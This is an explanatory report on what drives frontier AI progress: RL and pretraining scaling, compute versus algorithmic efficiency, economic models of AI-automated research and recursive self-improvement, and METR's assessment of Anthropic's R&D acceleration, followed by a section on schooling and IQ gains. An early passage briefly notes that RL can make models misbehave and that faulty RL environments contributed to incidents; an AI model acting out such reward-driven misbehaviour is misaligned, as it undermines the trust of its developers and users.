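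Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports the objections that a company could change its training to worsen the measured loss without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and says that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

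Pachocki's claim that pretraining creates the abilities is harder to test. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so the mathematical results may not have come from the lower loss. The distilled Qwen models offer some indirect support for Pachocki. They all learned from R1's answers, but the smallest did far worse on AIME than the largest. The quality of the starting model limited what later training could achieve, at least when that training was imitation.

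### The speed-up of 2024

The best score on the public index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models. A straight line through the reasoning models' record-setting scores starts in September 2024, about five points above the same line for non-reasoning models. A gain of that size would have taken about nine months at the non-reasoning models' pace.

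Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later scores. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall across the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, and an index built from several maths benchmarks. These lines show a one-off jump with reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain.

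In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the near-doubling of the ECI's pace to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October. RL could still be the cause of the ECI's change, even though April is five months before the first reasoning model. A trend line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to reach the higher scores that follow a jump. The two straight lines cross in about February 2024 when extended, so an early bend is roughly what one would expect from a jump in September.

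WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, is an exception. A single straight line fitted its results best, showing no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. The result is weak evidence because only about a year of data came from before reasoning models. Still, it fits the concern that progress may have sped up less outside maths and programming, which are easy to grade automatically and make up most of the three measures that accelerated.

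The overall trend also hides differences between companies. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the break in 2024 came from OpenAI alone, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor about a year later, possibly because the company adopted large-scale RL later. Public scores support the timing. The best Claude models gained about 12 points a year between July 2023 and September 2025, then about 22 a year until June 2026. The proposed cause is less certain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored more than seven points above its predecessor in February 2025, with almost no change in loss.

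### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as probably the largest model in the world. It scored 69% on the science test GPQA, compared with 31% for the original GPT-4 and 49% for GPT-4o, according to Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?*. Scaling up pretraining had improved performance, but the model was expensive to use, and the reasoning model o1 was better on most problems. Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI executive, concluded that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, because developers could still make easy gains in reasoning.

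GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 12 points higher on the index. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI could gain more from extra RL on a smaller model than from a larger pretraining run. Most of the compute in RL goes to generating attempts, so a model a tenth of the size can make about ten times as many with the same compute. Doing the same RL on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and chips than OpenAI had while its rivals were releasing new models. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

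### How far more RL can go

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time on measuring how scores rise with RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute that takes the model halfway from R₀ to the ceiling, and B is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and 59.6% at a hundred times C_mid, so the second tenfold increase adds only about three points.

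The team used the curve from the early part of a 100,000 chip-hour run to predict the run's final score, and the prediction was close. They also found that many choices of method change only how quickly a model approaches the ceiling, while some raise the ceiling itself, such as calculating the final layer with more precise numbers or using a larger model.

This kind of ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of tasks. Accuracy can't exceed 100% in any case, and a developer who switches to harder tasks starts on a new curve. The results show why a single run flattens out, but they don't establish a limit for RL as a whole.

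Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that switching from pretraining to RL reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In RL with right-or-wrong grading, it may write 10,000 tokens and receive at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It gets a full bit only if it had an even chance of success. At a success rate of 2%, an attempt provides 0.14 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain beforehand.

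But some bits are much more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from predicting text is about choosing between equally good words, while a grade shows whether a whole line of reasoning worked. A pretrained model may already be able to tackle a problem in several ways, and teaching it to choose the best one takes little information. This would explain how RL produced such large gains so quickly. It also suggests that gains will become harder once models use the best methods already available to them.

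*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses charts that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate the returns to RL and reasoning time. Raising a maths score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much reasoning per question, and the same rise through training would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord concluded that such increases in RL had been practical only because developers had started with so little of it. Ten times as much RL raises a model's total training compute by 9% if RL starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if RL starts at half. By July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4.

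If Ord is right, progress should have slowed in 2026 unless something else took over from RL. But the best score on the public index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, about 15 points a year, which is slightly faster than the earlier trend. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in early 2026, although Radar Digital notes that measures of capability did not speed up to match. Better pretraining may have made up for shrinking returns from RL, or RL may have kept its pace while the lower loss added little to test scores. The overall scores can't separate these explanations. A direct test would give the same RL training to an older and a newer pretrained model and compare the gains.

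## How the inputs combine, and which one limits machine progress

Past gains are easier to divide between training compute and efficiency than between pretraining and RL. But the input that contributed most to past gains isn't necessarily the one whose shortage limits progress now.

### Dividing the credit

If training compute grows threefold a year and efficiency grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Measured in doublings, training compute accounts for 44% of that growth (log 3 / log 12) and efficiency for 56% (log 4 / log 12).

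The split varies considerably with the efficiency estimate. The table holds compute growth at threefold and uses five published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain.

| Efficiency gain per year | Share from compute | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 81% | 19% |
| 2.7× | 53% | 47% |
| 4× | 44% | 56% |
| 6× | 38% | 62% |
| 10× | 32% | 68% |

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so a Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026 would mean that training compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grew fourfold a year, it would account for three-quarters of the combined growth on a log scale. However, this comparison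 uses models from two companies, and Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kaplan also said that public estimates of the training compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Such errors make methods look less important than they are. An analyst who believes a model took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it actually took 10²⁶ wrongly attributes a factor of four to compute instead of efficiency.

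Some gains can't be divided between algorithms and compute. A Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with the size of the training run, so part of the gain requires both the better network and the extra compute, and crediting that part to either one is a matter of convention.

### Better methods also cost compute

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Attribution calculations include only the compute used in the final training run, but researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. If a company uses most of its chips for experiments and finds a method that halves the compute needed for training, the calculation attributes the whole gain to efficiency.

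*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find still better algorithms. The paper separates compute by use and identifies four shortages that could weaken this loop: too few people for the research tasks that AI can't do, and too little compute for experiments, for running AI systems that do research, or for training the next model. Since these AI systems run on the same kind of chips as experiments, adding more of the systems can leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

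Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve because companies invest in compute for research. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, and under these assumptions the two rates must be proportional. If compute then took twice as long to double, the horizon would too. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they found that models might reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the horizon kept growing at its past rate.

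Their assumptions rule out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. Whether that is possible depends on how well research labour can replace the compute used for experiments.

### Would ten times the labour help?

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how two inputs combine. With equal weights, it is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is effective research, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured relative to its present level. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, like gas and electricity for heating, and complements when it is below 1. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

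The table keeps experiment compute fixed and increases only research labour.

| σ | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If σ is 2, a company with a huge supply of AI researchers could speed up its research enormously without buying more chips. If σ is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double the pace of research, because the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

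Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on how AI companies' mix of compute and researchers responds to prices. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute should buy much more compute per researcher. The ratio of compute to researchers should quadruple if σ is 2 and stay the same if σ is zero.

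The baseline model gave a high elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour, meaning they are strong substitutes. An alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments gave a σ of about zero.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose a company's compute per researcher rises a hundredfold as chips get cheaper. The company seems to have replaced people with compute on a large scale. But suppose the largest training runs also become a hundred times bigger, and researchers learn something useful only from experiments close to that size. Each researcher can then run only as many useful experiments as before, so the company has bought the extra compute just to keep its researchers working.

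The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough. Most of the improvements to Transformers tested in small runs give about the same gain at every scale, which favours the baseline. The growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs favours the alternative, since a very small experiment would have missed most of it. The data can't show which is right, because Whitfill and Wu had limited information on research compute and wages. They present their work as a first estimate.

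*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a thought experiment about a company with the usual compute but far fewer, slower and weaker researchers. Such a company would surely progress much more slowly. If removing labour slows progress that much, adding a similar amount should speed it up a lot, unless the present mix of labour and compute is somehow special.

When the inputs are complements, though, the formula predicts a large asymmetry. At σ = 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research to 18% of its former level, while raising it tenfold gives only 1.8 times as much. Companies might also be near the point where extra labour stops helping, because a company with far more researchers than its chips could support would gain by hiring fewer people and buying more chips. The thought experiment is more persuasive about researchers' quality and speed, which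 companies can't easily buy today.

### Dividing research among many workers

Even with plenty of compute, a company might struggle to use a million AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the observation that a second research team adds almost nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first, whereas a second factory doubles the output of goods. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results.

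Some research steps also have to happen in order. If a project needs four two-week rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the results of the one before, the project takes eight weeks however many chips the company has. More chips let the company run more projects at once, but to shorten each project it needs faster chips or a way to divide the steps.

Coordination is a separate difficulty. If 100 agents each choose at random from the same 100 ideas, they will test about 63 different ones and waste the rest of their effort on duplicates. Copies of one model may do worse, because they share biases and tend to prefer the same ideas. But new copies don't need years of education, and they can share code and experiment records immediately. Trammell therefore expects the move from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, followed by slower gains.

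Trammell adds this limit to the usual growth models. In those models, doubling the research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In his version, effective research equals either the total research effort or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Three outcomes are possible once AI does all the research:

- If coordination tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
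- If they improve faster than the technology being studied but more slowly than research effort, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which of these applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to improve the NanoGPT training record, then finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. He thinks that for most of history a shortage of researchers has held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so past growth provides little evidence about this limit.

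### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These models leave open how much AI is already speeding up AI research. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on pretraining, RL and training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents.

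Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capability work. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

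Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

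METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main published evidence is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

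The 1.9 figure depends on choices in the analysis:

- Reasonable alternatives give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower result: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.
- Unreleased models raise the estimate. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.
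- A sudden jump can look like faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data well.

The baseline is another weak point. METR says Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. AECI also favours tasks with easily checked answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. However, METR notes that some growth rates have risen again recently, and that AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' practical impact.

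### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance, tentatively about 80% according to Infobae. If Anthropic is improving its models at the estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without it, the rate would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. Because the 80% applies only to the acceleration, AI assistance would account for 38% of Anthropic's total progress.

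METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have driven much of Anthropic's underlying progress, because its steady growth also contributed to the earlier rate of progress. The finding covers only training compute, so faster growth in experiment compute or staff could have contributed to the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work suggests that much of the acceleration came from faster growth in money and other inputs, though it doesn't settle what part AI played.

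AI assistance explains less of the initial acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances that led to Claude Mythos Preview, and found that they had done so without significant help from the models then available. The case that AI assistance contributed therefore rests mainly on the period later in 2026, when better models were available and the acceleration continued.

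Employees give much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier was half that. According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they come from informal Slack polls and because individual productivity differs from a company's progress.

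Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In a simple version of the argument, code is half of a researcher's work and combines with the other half with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Eight times as much code then produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The argument assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

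If experiment compute grows more slowly than output per researcher, the company's progress rises by less than that output does. When σ is 0.5, making researchers 2.8 times as productive raises total research by less than half. METR's estimate of twofold progress could therefore be consistent with larger gains in individual productivity, or with smaller gains alongside other improvements.

In the essay on pretraining loss, OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models and could produce a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

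This need not contradict METR. Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning or the software around a model, where AI assistance may help more. Investments can also take years to produce results, so the models of early 2026 may reflect research that people did before good agents existed. The companies may differ, too. Both accounts are judgements about what would have happened without AI, and neither company has published a direct test, such as giving some teams the newest models and others older ones.

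### What agents can do without help

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task themselves. At a 23% success rate, the average time falls to 2.56 hours, a 1.2x speed-up. At 46%, it falls to 1.87 hours, a 1.6x speed-up. The benefit shrinks if mistakes are hard to spot.

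Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. By his estimate, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that convert capability scores into time horizons give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because people who already know a project can be up to ten times faster than the outside professionals whom METR times. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a three- or fourfold gap. Company work is also less tidy than benchmark tasks, and some requests are ambiguous or impossible.

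The tasks that agents can't do may matter more as the others become cheap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the most research that a company could do with unlimited compute if people still had to do some of the tasks:

maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the research that people could do alone, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which must be below 1 here, measures how well one research task can replace another. If the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), automating half of them at most doubles research, because everyone can move to the other half. Automating 90% allows at most a tenfold increase. With σ at 0.5, the limits rise to fourfold and a hundredfold.

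This makes the last few tasks very valuable to automate. It also fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where research had sped up mainly because AI assisted people, with signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Bot Mutiny reports that the most important parts of model training still needed people.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared models with human experts at choosing which experiments to run, work that might plausibly have remained human. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model or expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent programmed and ran them for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

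Better judgement of this kind could ease a shortage of experiment compute. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, ten times the labour gave 1.8 times the research. If each experiment also became 2.3 times as useful, the gain would rise to 3.7 times the original research. The result might not carry over to frontier-scale training, where a company can run only a few experiments and has to plan them over months.

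### Which input limits progress now?

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted most of the details.

Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, nevertheless sees compute as the bottleneck. His view is compatible with METR's because METR was looking for limits that would stop progress, while Brown was describing the resource Anthropic most wanted more of. A company short of chips would progress faster with more of them, but it may still have enough to keep improving its models.

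If the missing details support METR, faster progress is possible even without a change in the growth of compute. Mowshowitz concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI may be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement. This conclusion relies on extending a short, uncertain trend to a stage where AI would have to do the tasks that still need people. The limits on coordination that Trammell describes could also matter much more at that stage than they do now.

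Compute for experiments is the strongest candidate for the main limit on the rate of progress, because companies still want more chips even though their largest training runs use only part of what they have. This evidence is indirect, and people's time is a close second.

| Input | Evidence that it limits progress now | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Larger runs still lower the loss, and chips and power are scarce | Most Claude models of 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute |
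| Experiment compute | If only frontier-scale experiments count, labour can't replace it | The baseline estimate finds labour a strong substitute, and AI now chooses experiments more efficiently |
| Compute for running AI researchers | The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices | Companies keep expanding internal use, even while they ration customers |
| Human research labour | Agents fail on about half of OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks, and people still lead the most important work | The agents' success rate doubled in seven months |
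| New methods | Much of the past efficiency gain came from very few inventions | Measured capability and pretraining loss both improved quickly in 2026 |
| Data | Good human text is finite, and realistic tasks are slow to build | Repetition, synthetic text and RL have kept progress going |
| Coordination and waiting time | Some experiments must run in sequence, and copies of a model tend to repeat one another's ideas | Nobody has measured a limit, and AI agents can share their results instantly |

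## Schooling and tutoring: how far teaching raises human ability

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but pupils with high scores are also more likely to stay on, so the correlation overstates the effect of schooling. An AI company can measure the effect of extra text by training two copies of a model, one with the text and one without, but nobody can send the same child to school for both ten years and eleven. Researchers instead look for people of similar ability who received different amounts of schooling.

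### One more year of school

In *How much does education improve intelligence*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering about 616,000 people. They found a gain of roughly one to five IQ points for each extra year of education after age six. The range is wide because the studies made three different kinds of comparison.

Some studies compare adults who had the same IQ score as children but then spent different lengths of time in education. They were first tested at about age 12 on average, and again about 50 years later. Each extra year of education was associated with an adult score 1.2 IQ points higher.

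This method can overstate the gain from education because a childhood test measures ability with some error. Suppose pupils who go to university average 110 on the early test and the others average 95. Take one pupil from each group, both with a score of 110. The university pupil's score matches the group average, so the best guess of that pupil's true ability is 110. The other pupil scored 15 points above the group's average, and if a fifth of such differences is luck, the best guess is 107. This three-point difference exists before university starts, but over a four-year degree it would look like a gain of 0.75 points a year. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this error, and for a crude adult test, in British data that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had used. The estimated gain from a year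 of higher education fell to 0.4 points.

Reforms of the school-leaving age come closer to an experiment. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and districts made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men whose schooling differed because of where and when they grew up. Based on their test scores at military entry, each extra year of schooling raised IQ by an estimated 3.7 points. The average across all the reforms in the meta-analysis was 2.1 points.

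If a reform keeps in school the quarter of pupils who would otherwise have left, and the average score of all pupils rises by half a point, that quarter must have gained two points each on average, because the others got no extra schooling. Scaling up the gain in this way also multiplies any chance error in the overall average by four, which makes the estimates imprecise. The estimates apply only to pupils who would have left early, and may not hold for future university students.

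Cut-off dates for school entry provide another natural experiment. If a school admits children who turn six by 31 August, a child born on that day starts a year earlier than one born on 1 September. Few children have exactly those birthdays, so researchers plot scores against age within each year group, extend the lines for two adjacent groups to the cut-off date and measure the gap between them. A study of more than 12,000 Israeli children found that a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

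These comparisons give the largest gain, 5.2 points, partly because 38 of the 86 estimates come from tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. A year of school raised scores on those tests by 6.2 points and scores on the other tests by 3.8.

| Comparison | Gain per extra year (IQ points) | After adjusting for a possible bias towards publishing large effects |
|---|---|---|
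| Adults with equal childhood scores | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Pupils before and after a reform | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Children on either side of an entry date | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Genetic evidence falls within the same range. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants linked to longer schooling as a natural experiment and finds a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. This estimate could be wrong if the variants also affect test scores other than through schooling.

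### Why the yearly gains don't add up

Multiplying the gain from one year of school by the number of years is not a sound way to estimate the effect of a whole education. Thirteen years would come to 68 points at 5.2 points a year, or 16 at 1.2, but the year in which a child learns to read may well raise ability more than the thirteenth. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains from successive years add up. Eriksson and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect in the first two years of higher education than in later years.

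The entry-date figure is especially unsuitable for adding up. A child who starts school a year later is behind at age ten but usually gets the missing year before leaving. The comparison therefore reflects a temporary difference in schooling, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had checked whether the effect lasts into adulthood.

Evidence is mixed on how long the other gains last. In studies that compare adults who had equal childhood scores, a year of education adds 2.2 points at age 18 but only 0.5 at 83. The reform studies show no such decline. Their effect is 1.7 points at 18 and 2.4 at 71, and chance could explain the difference.

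### Specific skills or general intelligence?

An extra year of school could raise test scores by improving general intelligence (*g*) or by teaching separate skills that the tests include. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared the two explanations in 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten varied tests at about 70.

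If schooling works through *g* (general intelligence), it should raise all ten test scores. The data better fitted a model in which schooling had separate links to seven of the tests and none to *g*. The strongest link was with memory for the content of stories. The other three tests, which involved holding and rearranging items in mind, such as repeating digits backwards, showed no direct link with schooling.

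This favours specific skills only slightly, because all the models fit the data well and one standard measure of fit was almost identical for each (0.060 or 0.061). Participants also took only one test in childhood, and more than 50 years of work and ageing separated most people's schooling from the later tests, so a gain in *g* at 20 could have disappeared by 70.

*Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence*, from Neuroscience News, describes a trial with 985 participants of a programme that began at birth and lasted three years. The programme raised general intelligence (*g*) at age three but had no effect at five or eight. A general gain therefore doesn't necessarily last, while narrower gains from school can persist for decades. Narrower gains can also be very useful, since someone who has learned algebra can use it whether or not their *g* has changed.

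### Looking for school in brain scans

In 1972 Britain raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born from 1 September 1957. In *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, Judd and Kievit (2025) used this cut-off to test whether the extra year of school had affected brain structure about 46 years later. They had scans of more than 30,000 people from UK Biobank, a large health study, but most of their comparisons used about 5,000 people born within three years of the cut-off. They found no effect on the brain's total volume, the area or thickness of its surface, the condition of its white matter, or any individual region.

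A separate check compared about 230 people born in the month before or after the cut-off. The results favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by factors of about 12 to 18, but the check could have missed a real effect. UK Biobank volunteers are better educated than average, and the reform kept only about 10% of this group in school. Even if it had changed those people's brains by a full standard deviation, the group's average would have moved by only 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.13 in a group that small. The larger comparison is more sensitive, but it could also have missed a modest effect.

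In the same sample, people with more years of education had a larger brain surface area. That correlation alone would have suggested a different conclusion, but family background, genes or earlier ability could produce it even if schooling had no effect on the brain.

Judd and Kievit suggest that brain regions may expand while a person is learning and later return to their old size, leaving changes too fine for an ordinary scanner to detect. Any effect on brain structure may also have faded.

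### Fade-out

Gains from special programmes usually shrink after the programme ends, which researchers call fade-out. Hart, Bailey and colleagues measured it in 86 randomised trials with 56,662 children and adolescents (*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*). According to *Timing Matters*, a review of reading progress, about 45% of an initial cognitive gain remained after six to twelve months, and 18% after one to two years. At those rates, a gain of 0.40 standard deviations would shrink to 0.18 and then to 0.07, plus a small benefit that did not depend on the size of the initial gain. IQ gains from early programmes for disadvantaged children also fade. *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning* reports gains of up to seven or eight points at the end of training and one or two points three years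 later.

Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) think that calling this "catch-up", as many educators prefer to, hides the problem. Those educators reason that the children in the programme have forgotten nothing and the others have merely learned the same things. But in a randomised trial, the control group shows what would have happened to the treated children without the programme, so if the groups are now level, the treated children know no more than they would have known anyway. Bailey and colleagues also cite a review of trials that had raised IQ. After the programmes ended, the treated children's scores, which compare each child with others of the same age, fell while the control group's did not rise.

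There is only weak evidence that better teaching afterwards, a popular remedy, helps children build on their early gains. One study found that gains from Head Start, a US preschool programme, lasted longer in pupils who went on to better-funded schools. But in another study, which assigned pupils to teachers at random, the benefit of a good teacher faded just as fast when the next teacher was also good. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) even found that gains from an early maths course faded faster at sites where pupils learned more the following year, because a good class teaches children who didn't take the course what the others already know.

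Fade-out isn't always so severe. A British programme for young children's spoken language had an effect of 0.33 standard deviations at first and 0.22 at a later follow-up, according to *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*.

Some programmes also help people in adulthood, after the test gains have mostly faded. Children who attended the Perry Preschool in Michigan in the 1960s soon lost almost all their IQ advantage, but as adults they earned more and committed fewer crimes. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, found that such benefits are usually small, with an average effect on adult outcomes of about 0.04 standard deviations across 29 programmes. Nobody has identified what causes these benefits. Social skills don't readily explain them, because gains in social skills fade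 about as fast as gains in cognitive skills.

The effects of ordinary schooling seem to last longer than those of preschool. One reason may be that, as Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest, extra education leads to more complex jobs, which keep people's skills in use. The comparison groups also differ. A child who misses preschool learns the alphabet a year later, but someone who leaves school at 15 may never study what the others learned at 16.

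### Tutoring and the two-sigma claim

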